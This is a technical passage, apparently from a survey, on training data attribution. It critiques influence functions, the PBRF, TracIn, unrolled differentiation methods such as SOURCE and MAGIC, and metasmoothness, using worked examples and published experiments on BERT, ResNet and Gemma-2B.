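A more serious difficulty is that a high correlation between the influence estimate and the PBRF can't show that λ has a sensible value. As λ grows, both approach ε∇ℓ_k/λ, so they agree more closely whatever retraining would do. Testing λ requires a reference that doesn't depend on it, such as further training. Wei and colleagues found that λ = 0.01 matched further training better than the 0.001 that Bae and colleagues had used for their perceptrons.

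The PBRF is useful for research because it isolates the errors that a better algorithm could fix. If someone compared two solvers against cold-start retraining, most of the mismatch would come from the gaps, which are the same for both solvers. Choi and colleagues list several papers that use the PBRF this way, including Klochkov and Liu's work on LiSSA. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the PBRF as the target for language models, and *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (2024) uses the same proximal Bregman objective.

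The PBRF can also help find mislabelled examples. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the examples in their MNIST subset, trained a perceptron, and ranked the examples by how much removing each one would change its own loss. The top 20% by PBRF score contained over 80% of the mislabelled examples, and influence estimates gave similar results. A random 20% of the examples would contain about 20% of the mislabelled ones. The paper compares the scores only with random inspection. Mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss, so sorting by loss might have worked as well.

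None of this helps someone who wants to know what retraining would do, such as a developer deciding whether to delete some documents and train again. They need the cold-start result, and on MNIST the estimates' Pearson correlations with that result ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. Pushing a trained model away from an example also doesn't recreate a model that never learned from it. What the network learned from the example early in training may still affect its other predictions, and the PBRF is designed to preserve those predictions on the training data. In the three-parameter regression, the PBRF for removing the second example is exactly the original model, so it misses the entire cold-start change, as the influence estimate does.

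Bae and colleagues reply that the usual applications do not need exact leave-one-out retraining, and that the effect of longer training is a nuisance. This is a good reason to exclude the non-convergence gap, because extra passes over the other data are irrelevant to a question about example k. It is a weaker reason to exclude the other two gaps. The proximity gap depends on λ, which people usually choose to make the computation stable. The warm-start gap includes what the example contributed earlier in training, which is what someone tracing the origin of a behaviour wants to know. Some of that gap may be drift between runs that no method could attribute to a particular example, and the decomposition cannot separate the two. *Under the Influence* notes that leave-one-out retraining is sensitive to randomness in training.

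The PBRF is therefore better for testing whether influence functions are calculated accurately than for testing whether they are useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, correctly presents it as a way to formulate influence functions without unrealistic assumptions. But the PBRF avoids those assumptions by changing the quantity being estimated, so it gives no new reason to trust a prediction about retraining. A high influence score can still suggest which data to remove in a retraining experiment, but the experiment would have to confirm the effect.

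Other papers have proposed different targets. Wei and colleagues suggest that anyone who has only the final model should measure its sensitivity to an example rather than the example's contribution, because the final parameters do not record how training reached them. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies how the data affect the distribution of models that random initialisation and batching can produce. It derives influence functions as a limit of unrolled differentiation, without assuming convexity. Schioppa and colleagues argue that influence functions predict the effect of fine-tuning on the changed loss for a limited number of steps, and that the prediction becomes less accurate as fine-tuning continues.

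## BERT and ResNet: two training runs that drift apart

The parameters of two training runs can diverge even if they start from the same values and the runs use the same batches in the same order, differing only in the weight of one example. Schioppa and colleagues argue that this divergence is the main reason influence functions predict retraining badly. It can occur even when both runs continue from the trained parameters, so it is separate from the warm-start gap.

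They reached this view by examining five assumptions that people make when they use influence functions:

- The loss is strictly convex, so each ε leads to a single set of trained parameters.
- The Hessian has an inverse that a computer can calculate reliably.
- Only the end point of training matters, and the path to it does not.
- The effects of separate training steps simply add up.
- The trained parameters change roughly in proportion to ε.

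They found ways to avoid or repair most of these, but concluded that the change in the parameters stops being proportional to ε once a run is long enough, and that a better algorithm cannot fix this.

### A nearby stationary point

Schioppa and colleagues' proof that the influence formula does not need convexity also covers training that stops at a point θ_s where the gradient is not zero. They look for a nearby θ at which the reweighted loss has the same gradient that the original loss has at θ_s:

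∇L(θ) − ε∇ℓ_k(θ) = ∇L(θ_s).

At ε = 0, θ_s is a solution. If H is invertible, the implicit function theorem gives one solution near θ_s for each small ε, with derivative H⁻¹∇ℓ_k at ε = 0. If θ_s is a stationary point, the right side is zero, so the solution is a stationary point of the reweighted loss. If the eigenvalues of H are also all positive, they stay positive for small enough ε, and the solution is a local minimum.

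This argument doesn't involve training, so a training run may not reach the nearby stationary point. If θ_s is a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some directions and up in others, the nearby stationary point is also a saddle point, and gradient descent will usually move away from it. Even if the nearby point is a minimum, a run that starts somewhere else may end at a different minimum.

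When the Hessian is singular, Schioppa and colleagues hold the parameters fixed along the flat directions and apply the theorem to the others. In practice they keep only the directions with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, which they find with Arnoldi iteration. This stabilises the calculation but adds a constraint that retraining doesn't have, since retraining can also change the parameters along the flat directions.

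### Following the response through training

To take the path into account, let θ_ε(t) be the parameters after t steps with example k downweighted by ε, and let L_t be the loss on the batch at step t. Each update is

θ_ε(t+1) = θ_ε(t) − η_t[∇L_t(θ_ε(t)) − ε∇ℓ_k(θ_ε(t))].

The starting parameters are the same for every ε, so the response r(t), the derivative of θ_ε(t) at ε = 0, starts at zero. Differentiating the update gives

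r(t+1) = (I − η_tH_t)r(t) + η_t∇ℓ_k(θ(t)),

where θ(t) is the full-data run and H_t is the Hessian of L_t at θ(t). Adding up all T steps gives the form in which Schioppa and colleagues state the result:

r(T) = Σ η_t∇ℓ_k(θ(t)) − Σ η_tH_t r(t).

The first sum contains the direct pushes from downweighting the example. The second sum arises because the two runs have different parameters after the first push, so the remaining data also have different gradients.

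TracIn, a widely used method for estimating influence, leaves out the second sum. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to answer a different question. The paper defines the influence of a training example on a test example as the total fall in the test example's loss over the steps that used the training example. If each step uses one example, the influences of all the training examples add up exactly to the fall in that loss over training. For a small step, the fall is about η_t times the inner product of the two examples' gradients, and TracIn adds up these products. A practical version uses only a few saved checkpoints.

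TracIn describes a single training run well. On a small MNIST network, the approximate and actual changes in test loss at each step had a Pearson correlation of 0.978. But TracIn doesn't describe what would have happened without the example. Schioppa and colleagues point out that if the loss changes at only one step, TracIn's sum has only one term, even though the change affects every later step.

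Garima and colleagues themselves said that TracIn explains the change in loss during training, not the effect of removing an example and retraining. They considered the effect of retraining a worse thing to measure when the data contain near-copies, because removing one copy at a time misses their combined effect. The missing sum is therefore an error only when people use TracIn to predict retraining.

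The error can be large for that purpose. In a direction with constant curvature h and gradient component g, TracIn gives a response of gηT after T steps at learning rate η, which keeps growing as training continues. The true response levels off at g/h if h is positive and η is small enough, and grows exponentially if h is negative. When Schioppa and colleagues retrained BERT with stochastic gradient descent, TracIn predicted the parameter changes less accurately than the full recursion did, except at their smallest perturbation, ε = 0.0001.

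### A run that ends in a different minimum

A loss with a single parameter is enough to show how a correct response can still give a wrong prediction. Let

L(θ) = θ⁴/4 − θ²/2.

This has minima at −1 and 1, separated by a maximum at 0, where the curvature is −1. Let ℓ_k = −θ, so the gradient of example k is always −1 and downweighting it pushes θ downwards. With η = 0.1, each step is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − 0.1[θ(t)³ − θ(t) + ε].

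Both runs start at θ = 0.001. While θ is small, the cubic term is negligible and the difference between θ and ε grows by 10% per step. A run therefore ends near 1 if it starts above ε, as it does when ε = 0.0005, and near −1 if it starts below ε, as it does when ε = 0.002.

The full-data run ends at 1, where H = 2, so the influence function predicts a shift of −ε/2. For ε = 0.0005, the reweighted run ends at 0.99975, as predicted. For ε = 0.002, the predicted end point is 0.999, but the reweighted run ends at −1.001. The reweighted loss has a minimum at 0.999, as the theorem about nearby stationary points guarantees, but this run never reaches it.

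Computing the response through the whole run doesn't help. Here the recursion is r(t+1) = [1.1 − 0.3θ(t)²]r(t) − 0.1, which gives these values.

| Step | Full-data θ | Response | Predicted shift, ε = 0.0005 | Actual shift, ε = 0.0005 | Predicted shift, ε = 0.002 | Actual shift, ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.007 | −5.7 | −0.0029 | −0.0029 | −0.011 | −0.011 |
| 50 | 0.117 | −114 | −0.057 | −0.058 | −0.229 | −0.231 |
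| 69 | 0.595 | −404 | −0.202 | −0.254 | −0.808 | −1.189 |
| 80 | 0.919 | −163 | −0.081 | −0.186 | −0.326 | −1.840 |
| 100 | 0.999 | −3.1 | −0.0015 | −0.0047 | −0.006 | −1.999 |
| 150 | 1.000 | −0.5 | −0.00025 | −0.00025 | −0.001 | −2.001 |

The response grows until step 69, while the full-data run is near the maximum and negative curvature pushes neighbouring runs apart. After that the curvature is positive and pulls runs in the same valley back together, so the response shrinks to −1/2, the influence function's value. The final response therefore doesn't show that a slightly larger ε would have sent the run to the other minimum. A derivative at ε = 0 depends only on arbitrarily small ε, and every ε below about 0.001 leads to the minimum near 1. Checking the response halfway through could at least have shown that the run was passing through a sensitive stage.

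The predictions also don't get steadily worse as the run gets longer. For ε = 0.0005, the prediction is less than half the actual shift at step 80 but correct again by step 150. For ε = 0.002, it is accurate at step 50, although the run has already crossed zero by then. TracIn does worse than either. It estimates the response as −0.1 times the number of steps. At step 69 this gives −6.9, while the true value is −404. At step 150 it gives −15, which is 30 times too large.

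The result also depends on when the downweighting starts. If we train on all the data until step 69, when θ is already 0.595, and only then apply ε = 0.002, the run ends at 0.999, as predicted. Neural networks seem to behave similarly. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that the effect weakened rapidly as training went on. A cold start goes through this early stage, which a warm start skips.

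### A limit on how far the runs can separate

Schioppa and colleagues derived an upper bound on the distance between the two runs, which we can call u(t). Suppose that the gradient of example k is never longer than C, and that the gradient of each batch loss, with or without the reweighting, changes by at most A times the distance moved. The two updates at step s then differ by at most η_s[Cε + Au(s)]. Since the runs start together, adding up the steps gives

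u(t) ≤ Cε Σ η_s + Σ η_sA u(s), with both sums over s < t.

The distance appears on both sides, and the discrete Gronwall lemma removes it from the right. Let S be the integrated learning rate over the whole run, and let P(t) be the product of the factors (1 + η_sA) for s < t, with P(0) = 1. The claim is that u(t) ≤ CεS P(t) at every step. It is true at t = 0, where u is zero. If it is true at all earlier steps, then

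u(t) ≤ CεS[1 + Σ η_sA P(s)].

Each term η_sA P(s) equals P(s+1) − P(s), so the sum collapses to P(t) − 1 and the bracket is P(t), which proves the claim. Because 1 + x is never more than exp(x), P(T) is at most exp(AS), and so

u(T) ≤ CεS exp(AS) ≤ CεS[1 + exp(2AS)].

The last expression is the published bound. It has 2A in the exponent because the published proof replaces a sum with its exponential, which is larger.

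Schioppa and colleagues infer from this bound that as S grows, the distance is no longer of order ε, so a first-order expansion in ε becomes invalid. This does not follow, because for a fixed number of steps and fixed learning rates, S is a constant and the bound is still proportional to ε. If the losses are smooth, the final parameters are also a differentiable function of ε, because they come from applying T smooth updates in sequence. The linear prediction is therefore accurate for small enough ε, however long the run is.

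Removing an example fixes ε at 1/n, which may be too large for the linear prediction to be accurate. The prediction's error comes mainly from the square of the distance between the runs. If the distance grows like ε exp(AS), the error can grow like ε² exp(2AS), so the ratio of error to distance can grow like ε exp(AS). In this worst case, the largest ε for which the prediction is accurate shrinks exponentially as the integrated learning rate rises. Their practical conclusion, that a prediction may hold for only a limited number of steps, can therefore be right even though the stated reason is wrong.

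But an upper bound can't show that runs actually diverge. In the earlier example of averaging 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, suppose both runs start at θ = 4 with η = 0.1, and one leaves out the 10. After 200 steps the runs are 1.5 apart and no longer moving. With C = 7.5, A = 1 and S = 20, the bound is about 7 × 10¹⁸. It is this large because it allows for curvature that pushes the runs apart at every step, while the curvature in this problem always pulls them together.

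Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, had already derived limits on the expected distance between two runs of stochastic gradient descent on datasets that differ in one example. If the loss on every example is strongly convex with curvature of at least m, and the learning rate is constant and small enough, the expected distance never exceeds 2C/(mn), however long training continues. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the limit is 2CS/n, which grows only in proportion to the integrated learning rate. The distance can grow exponentially only if the loss is not convex, because a step can then multiply it by up to 1 + ηA.

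### A tighter bound and its gap

Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, claim a less conservative result. They write the response as a sum of the pushes η_t∇ℓ_k(θ(t)), each multiplied by the factors (I − η_aH_a) for all later steps a. They assume that from some step onwards the learning rate is small enough that η_t‖H_t‖ < 1, where ‖H_t‖ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of H_t. They deduce that the later factors can't enlarge the response, and that the response stays finite in an endless run if the gradient of example k also shrinks by a constant factor each time the example comes up.

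The deduction fails if the Hessian has negative eigenvalues. Near θ = 0 in the double well, η‖H‖ is only 0.1, but the response grows by a factor of 1 − 0.1 × (−1) = 1.1 at every step. Schioppa and colleagues' ResNet had an eigenvalue of about −5 and an initial learning rate of 0.1. Such curvature would multiply the distance between two runs by 1.5 at each step for as long as it lasted.

Where there is no negative curvature, the bound holds, but for the response, not for the distance between the runs at a particular ε. In the double well, the response stays finite while the distance at ε = 0.002 reaches 2. Liu and Yang also conclude that an example's influence may not exist if its gradient does not shrink. In the double well, the gradient is always −1, but the response still settles because positive curvature limits it.

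They support their focus on gradients with a logistic regression on MNIST, in which they removed 100 training images one at a time. The error in the estimated parameters rose roughly linearly with the length of the removed image's gradient. But the estimated shift is itself proportional to the gradient, so one would expect this pattern even if the estimates were equally accurate for every image. The result therefore doesn't show that large gradients make the estimates worse relative to the size of the effect.

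### How fast the runs separated

The bound doesn't determine how real networks behave, so the measurements matter more. Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, and trained a ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-10. They fixed the batch order and all other random choices.

For each network, two runs continued from a checkpoint partway through training, one of them with extra weight ε on a batch of 16 training examples. (Because this adds weight, ε has the opposite sign to the one in the formulas above.) In both networks, the logarithm of the distance between the runs rose steeply at first. It then rose more slowly, in nearly a straight line against the integrated learning rate, which means that the distance grew roughly exponentially. For BERT, the fitted lines had an R² of at least 0.9 and slopes between 30 and 130. At BERT's learning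 rate of 0.00001, 1,000 steps add 0.01 to the integrated learning rate, so the distance grows by a factor of between 1.35 and 3.7 every 1,000 steps.

This is much better evidence of divergence than the bound. But exponential growth by itself doesn't mean that linear predictions fail. In the double well, the distance at ε = 0.0005 grew twentyfold between steps 20 and 50, while the prediction stayed within about 1% of the actual distance.

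The slopes are more informative. If the distance were proportional to ε, a larger ε would move the whole line upwards without changing its slope. Schioppa and colleagues report that the slope depended on ε, which suggests that BERT's response was no longer linear for at least some of the values they tried. The theorem also covers only plain gradient descent, whereas they trained BERT with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. They only sketch how to extend the proof to such optimisers.

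### Predictions that fade

Next, they tested how long influence scores predict changes in loss. They chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples, and computed the influence scores at a fixed checkpoint. For each training example, they continued training with its loss downweighted by ε = 1/100, and at every step compared the 16 test losses with those of an unmodified run. They then calculated the Pearson correlation across the 512 pairs of predicted and actual changes at each step. They repeated the experiment with new examples, nine times for ResNet and 25 times for BERT.

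For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and took longer to disappear. This low peak does not seem typical of image classifiers, because a vision transformer trained on the same images had a high peak before its correlation faded. The correlation also faded for T5, another language model. BERT's correlation faded more slowly with stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, so the optimiser probably explains part of the difference between BERT and ResNet.

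Changing how the scores were computed did not prevent the fading. Using three checkpoints in TracIn instead of one gave a slightly lower peak for BERT, and adjusting the gradients for Adam's rescaling made the predictions worse. The choice of solver made a bigger difference. With conjugate gradients, the inverse-Hessian scores had no predictive power at any step, because the Hessian had negative eigenvalues. Conjugate residuals, a similar method that allows negative eigenvalues, did give predictive scores, so the failure came from the solver and not from the influence function itself.

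The experiment has limited relevance to removing a single example because it used an ε 500 times as large. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so removing one corresponds to ε = 1/50,000, while the experiment used 1/100. If the batch loss is an average, downweighting an image by 1/100 makes its total weight negative, so training raises the loss on that image instead of ignoring it. The effects of a smaller ε might have stayed predictable for longer, but they would have been harder to measure.

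The correlation could also fade for a simpler reason than a nonlinear response to ε. The scores come from a single checkpoint, while the response and the test examples' gradients both change as training continues. An out-of-date score would lose its correlation with the measured changes in loss even if those changes were exactly proportional to ε. Repeating the test with a smaller ε would help tell these explanations apart. If the measured changes shrank in proportion to ε, a method that followed the response through the whole run could in principle predict them.

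Schioppa and colleagues go further and call it incorrect to evaluate influence functions by retraining from scratch. Their results show that a score from one checkpoint can become useless after a little more training. They don't show that this happens in every model, and it doesn't happen in strongly convex ones. Retraining is also still a valid test for someone who needs to know what retraining would do.

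### Correcting a prediction in 50 steps

If the scores are reliable only for a short time, they can still guide changes that take only a few steps. Schioppa and colleagues tried this on test examples that a model had misclassified. For each one, they found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, which they call proponents. They relabelled these proponents with the test example's correct label and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps, giving them extra weight. In another version, they used the 50 training examples that most opposed the prediction and kept their labels. As a baseline, they relabelled random training examples whose original label matched the wrong prediction.

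On SST2, both versions corrected far more of BERT's errors than the baseline did. On CIFAR-10, relabelling the proponents raised ResNet's success rate by only 2% on average and needed 6% fewer steps. Fine-tuning on the opponents did not work there, and only 54% of them had the label the test image needed. Schioppa and colleagues suggest the gains were smaller for ResNet because its influence scores had been less predictive.

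Most labels in these two datasets are already correct, so relabelling the proponents usually meant giving them false labels. A more realistic test used Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless, often wrongly. The researchers picked 14 misclassified comments, each with a highly ranked proponent that they judged to be mislabelled. Correcting the proponent's label and fine-tuning on it fixed the prediction after an average of 3.0 steps, compared with 5.1 when they swapped the proponents among the comments. The matched proponents also left slightly more of the other predictions unchanged, 98.1% compared with 96.3%.

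These 14 hand-picked cases are weak evidence of how often the method would work. They also don't show that the mislabelled comments caused the original errors, because training on a similar, correctly labelled comment would probably correct a prediction whatever had caused the mistake. The experiments did not compare influence scores with a simple search for similar text.

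## Differentiating through a whole training run

An influence score from one checkpoint can soon go out of date. Unrolled differentiation instead follows the steps that training took. It doesn't require the model to be at a minimum or the Hessian to be invertible, and it accounts for when the model saw each example.

### How one step affects the end of the run

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, compared two runs of stochastic gradient descent with the same starting parameters and the same batches, except that one run leaves out a single training example. They call the difference between the two runs' parameters the example's SGD-influence.

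Suppose each batch has B examples and example k is in the batch at step s. Leaving it out, while still dividing by B, moves the parameters by exactly (η_s/B)∇ℓ_k(θ(s)). If the example doesn't appear again, each later step multiplies the gap between the runs by about Z(t) = I − η_tH_t, the same factor as in the recursion for the response. After T steps, the gap is approximately

Z(T−1) Z(T−2) ⋯ Z(s+1) (η_s/B)∇ℓ_k(θ(s)).

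If the example appears in several passes over the data, each appearance adds a term of this form. TracIn leaves out the factors Z(t).

Each later step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh along a direction whose curvature h stays constant. The table shows how much of the original gap remains for η = 0.1.

| Curvature h | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | almost 0 |
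| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.01 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| −0.1 | 1.10 | 2.7 | 21,000 |

Only recent examples matter in steep directions, while early and late examples have equal effect in flat ones. The effect of an early example grows during training if the curvature h is negative, or if h is positive and the learning rate is above 2/h.

For example, a run might make one pass through the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, starting from θ = 0, with one number per step and η = 0.5. Leaving out the 10 lowers the final θ by 3.47 if the 10 comes last, but by only 0.31 if it comes first, because each of the four later steps halves its effect. The formula gives both values exactly, because the curvature is constant and each number appears only once. The influence function at the mean gives −1.2 regardless of the order.

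Tracking a separate gap for every training example would be slow, so Hara and colleagues work backwards. They start with a vector, the gradient of a test loss at the final parameters. At each step, from last to first, they take the inner product of this vector with the gradient of each example in the batch, then multiply the vector by Z(t). One backward pass scores every training example for that test loss. The pass never forms a Hessian, but it needs the parameters from every step.

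They tested the method on samples of 200 training examples from three datasets, leaving out each example in turn. The table gives Kendall's τ between the estimated and actual effects on validation loss, averaged over 100 samples. They linearised the validation loss when computing both effects, so the test covers only errors in the parameters.

| Data | Logistic regression, SGD-influence | Logistic regression, inverse Hessian | Network, SGD-influence | Network, inverse Hessian |
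|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (tabular data) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 20Newsgroups (text) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The setup of the comparison favours SGD-influence. The logistic regressions ran for 5 to 20 passes, so they may not have converged, and the inverse-Hessian estimates for the networks used a very large damping of 1.0. The networks had two layers of eight units and trained for 100 steps. Even so, SGD-influence put more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order (τ = 0.45).

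The paper's theoretical guarantees are also weak. For strongly convex losses, its bound on the error is larger than its bound on the effect itself, so an estimate of zero would also satisfy it. For non-convex losses, the error bound grows exponentially with √T, even though the learning rate shrinks as 1/√T.

The scores still helped find harmful training images. Removing the 100 worst lowered a convolutional network's test error in 25 of 30 trials on MNIST and 26 of 30 on CIFAR-10. Retracing only the last of the 20 passes worked about as well, as expected if most effects decay. However, in the main experiment Hara and colleagues left the images out only during that last pass, the same one this shortcut retraces.

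### SOURCE: averaging the curvature over segments

Storing the parameters from every step soon becomes impractical. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, needs only a few checkpoints, typically six. It divides the run into segments, usually three, and replaces the Hessian, gradient and learning rate in each segment with their averages.

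The product formula then becomes a geometric series. In a direction with average curvature h and average gradient component g, a segment of K steps at learning rate η contributes approximately

(g/n)[1 − exp(−ηKh)]/h.

Each later segment multiplies this by exp(−ηKh), with its own values of η, K and h. For a single segment with η = 0.1 and K = 100, the factor multiplying g/n is 1.0 at h = 1, 9.5 at h = 0.01 and 10 at h = 0. An undamped influence function would give 1, 100 and infinity. The effect of a single segment therefore resembles damping of 1/(ηK), as with early stopping.

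The segments can also be separate stages of training. If a model trains on one dataset and then on another, SOURCE can estimate how much of the effect of an example in the first dataset remains after training on the second. An ordinary influence function has to treat the two datasets as one.

SOURCE needs fewer checkpoints but loses detail about the run. It estimates an average over random batch orders, so it can't distinguish an example that came early in a segment from one that came late. It treats the Hessians and gradients at different steps as statistically independent, and its averages may be inaccurate if the curvature changes quickly, as it may when pre-training a large language model. In practice it also uses the Gauss–Newton Hessian, so the effects it estimates can persist or decay but never grow, and it can't capture how two runs separate near the maximum of the double well.

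Bae and colleagues trained networks on random halves of a FashionMNIST subset and compared the results with predictions from a single full-data model. SOURCE had an LDS of 0.46, influence functions 0.30 and TracIn 0.20. Hydra, which unrolls training but sets every Hessian to zero, scored 0.16, so the factors Z(t) seem to matter. Influence functions did worse than TracIn on networks trained for only three passes on partly corrupted data, while SOURCE still did best.

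Some of SOURCE's advantage may come from better damping, because the influence functions had a damping of only 10⁻⁸. With six checkpoints, SOURCE also takes about six times as much compute as influence functions. A version that averages the parameters within each segment takes less compute and scored 0.42.

### MAGIC: the exact derivative of one run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) ask how different training data would have changed one particular model. They fix the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice, so the trained model depends only on the weight w_i of each training example. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and removing example k sets w_k to 0. In terms of ε, w_k = 1 − nε.

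Any output of the trained model, such as the loss on one test example, is now a deterministic function f(w) of n numbers. MAGIC computes its exact gradient at w = (1, …, 1) and predicts the output without a set S of examples as

f(1, …, 1) − Σ ∂f/∂w_i, summing over the examples in S.

One gradient therefore gives a prediction for every possible set, and the only approximation is the straight line. The calculation has four steps:

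1. Train on all the data, saving some of the intermediate states. A state includes the parameters and any running averages that the optimiser keeps.
2. Differentiate the output with respect to the final state.
3. Go back one training step, and find how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the output through that step. Add the results to the examples' totals.
4. Use the chain rule to get the derivative with respect to the earlier state, then repeat from step 3 until the start of training.

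For plain stochastic gradient descent, this gives the same derivative as Hara and colleagues' backward pass. MAGIC also handles optimisers such as Adam. This matters because applying the formula for plain gradient descent to a model trained with AdamW, a common variant, causes large errors, as Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*

MAGIC avoids storing every state by using REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2025). Because training is deterministic, REPLAY can recreate any state by rerunning training from an earlier one. In a run of 1,000 steps, it might save every hundredth state. To go back through the last hundred steps, it reruns them from step 900 and saves every tenth state, then reruns the last ten steps and saves every state. After differentiating through those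 ten steps, it deletes their states and recreates the ten before them. This requires storing about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000, and takes about as much computation as four training runs.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on a ResNet-9 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on two language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, on 4,608 Wikipedia passages and Gemma-2B on about 270,000 examples of instructions and responses. For Gemma-2B they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For each model, they removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same random choices, and compared the predicted and actual losses on 32 to 50 test examples.

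With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on the ResNet-9 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. Two existing methods, TRAK and an influence function with an approximate Gauss–Newton Hessian, reached about 0.25 on the ResNet-9 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predictions nearly matched the actual losses, while those of the existing methods were of the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's scores fell as the share of data removed rose to 20%.

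A linear estimate can therefore predict the effect of small removals very well, even in a deep network. Much of the error in earlier estimates must have come from the slope they used. But fixing the random choices also puts TRAK at a disadvantage in the comparison, because it averages over several models and so isn't designed to predict one particular run.

MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training for each test example. For one CIFAR-10 image it took about 15 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor, and the other two methods took 20 to 100 times as long. But their running time barely rises with more test examples, so MAGIC loses its advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 test examples. It is most useful for comparing many possible removals by their effect on a few predictions. If someone already knows which examples to remove, retraining once takes less compute and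 gives the exact answer.

### Why an exact derivative can miss the effect of removal

The derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, but removing the example changes its weight from 1 to 0. For the average, differentiating through a converged run therefore gives the same error as the influence function.

The error can be far larger if one example alone determines part of the model. Suppose a parameter θ starts at 0 and only one example affects it, with loss ½(θ − 2)² and weight w. With η = 0.1, gradient descent reaches θ = 2[1 − (1 − 0.1w)^T] after T steps. Without the example, θ stays at 0.

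| Steps | θ with the example | Actual change on removal | Change predicted by the exact derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| 5 | 0.819 | −0.819 | −0.656 |
| 20 | 1.757 | −1.757 | −0.540 |
| 100 | 2.000 | −2.000 | −0.0006 |

As with the second example in the three-parameter regression, the derivative shrinks towards zero once the model fits the example, even though removing the example still undoes everything the model learned from it.

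Removing a random 1% of CIFAR-10 is an easier case, because each class has 5,000 images and most of the removed images have similar ones still in the training set. High scores on random subsets are therefore weaker evidence that MAGIC would detect the effect of a single unusual example that the network had memorised.

Making small changes and recomputing the derivative after each avoids a long extrapolation. Engstrom and colleagues choose training data this way, repeatedly adding or removing copies of some examples. Gemma-2B trained on the chosen data reached 42.5% accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 41.2% when trained on all the data and 41.8% with an earlier selection method.

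### Metasmoothness

A straight line also predicts the output poorly if the output changes erratically as the weights change. Engstrom and colleagues found that exact derivatives through standard training were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimisation. They therefore measure how smoothly a training procedure responds to changes in its inputs, which they call metasmoothness.

The measurement takes three training runs: one with no change, one with a small change of size a, and one with a change of 2a in the same direction. If f(0), f(a) and f(2a) are the resulting outputs, the measure is

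|f(2a) − 2f(a) + f(0)|/a².

This is zero if the three outputs lie on a straight line, so lower values mean a smoother response.

To compare training procedures, they use a simpler score based on the parameters. A parameter counts as +1 if it changes in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third, and as −1 if it reverses. The score is the average of these values, weighted by how much each parameter changes between the first and third runs. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a smoother training procedure.

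This score can miss a jump. In the double well, ε = 0, 0.002 and 0.004 lead to end points of 1, −1.001 and −1.002. Both changes are negative, so the score is a perfect 1, although almost all the movement comes from the first change. The measure based on outputs gives about 500,000. In a network with millions of parameters, a jump would probably reverse the direction in which many of them change, making the score more informative there.

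Engstrom and colleagues scored many versions of a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. Three choices consistently made training smoother, at a small cost in accuracy:

- making the network wider
- placing batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics of the batch, before the activation function instead of after it
- scaling down the network's final outputs.

Batch size also mattered. Derivatives were more useful for optimising the smoother versions, which suggests that the score measures something relevant. But this study changed the pixels of 1,000 training images rather than the weights of examples, so MAGIC's results are more direct evidence about weights. Its ResNet-9 was wide, used batches of 1,000 images and multiplied its final outputs by 0.04.

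The language models needed a different adjustment. Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside the root, 10⁻⁶ for Gemma-2B and 10⁻⁸ for GPT-2, to keep the derivative finite.

They also found that training for a few hundred steps before starting the analysis was enough to make the rest of training smooth. The analysis then leaves out whatever the model learned from the data in those steps, and early training is when small changes most easily make runs diverge. So MAGIC's high scores apply to procedures that people have chosen or adjusted to be smooth. If someone has already trained a model in a less smooth way, changing the procedure would mean analysing a different model.

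### Combining many predictions in one backward pass

Explaining 500 predictions with MAGIC takes 500 backward passes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by combining predictions. Because differentiation is linear, a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of test gradients returns the same weighted sum of the predictions' influence scores. Fifty passes can therefore compute 50 different weighted sums of the scores for all 500 predictions.

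The method then estimates each prediction's scores as the closest vector it can build from the 50 measured ones. Finding this vector also requires one forward differentiation through training for each backward pass, so the number of backward passes understates the total computation.

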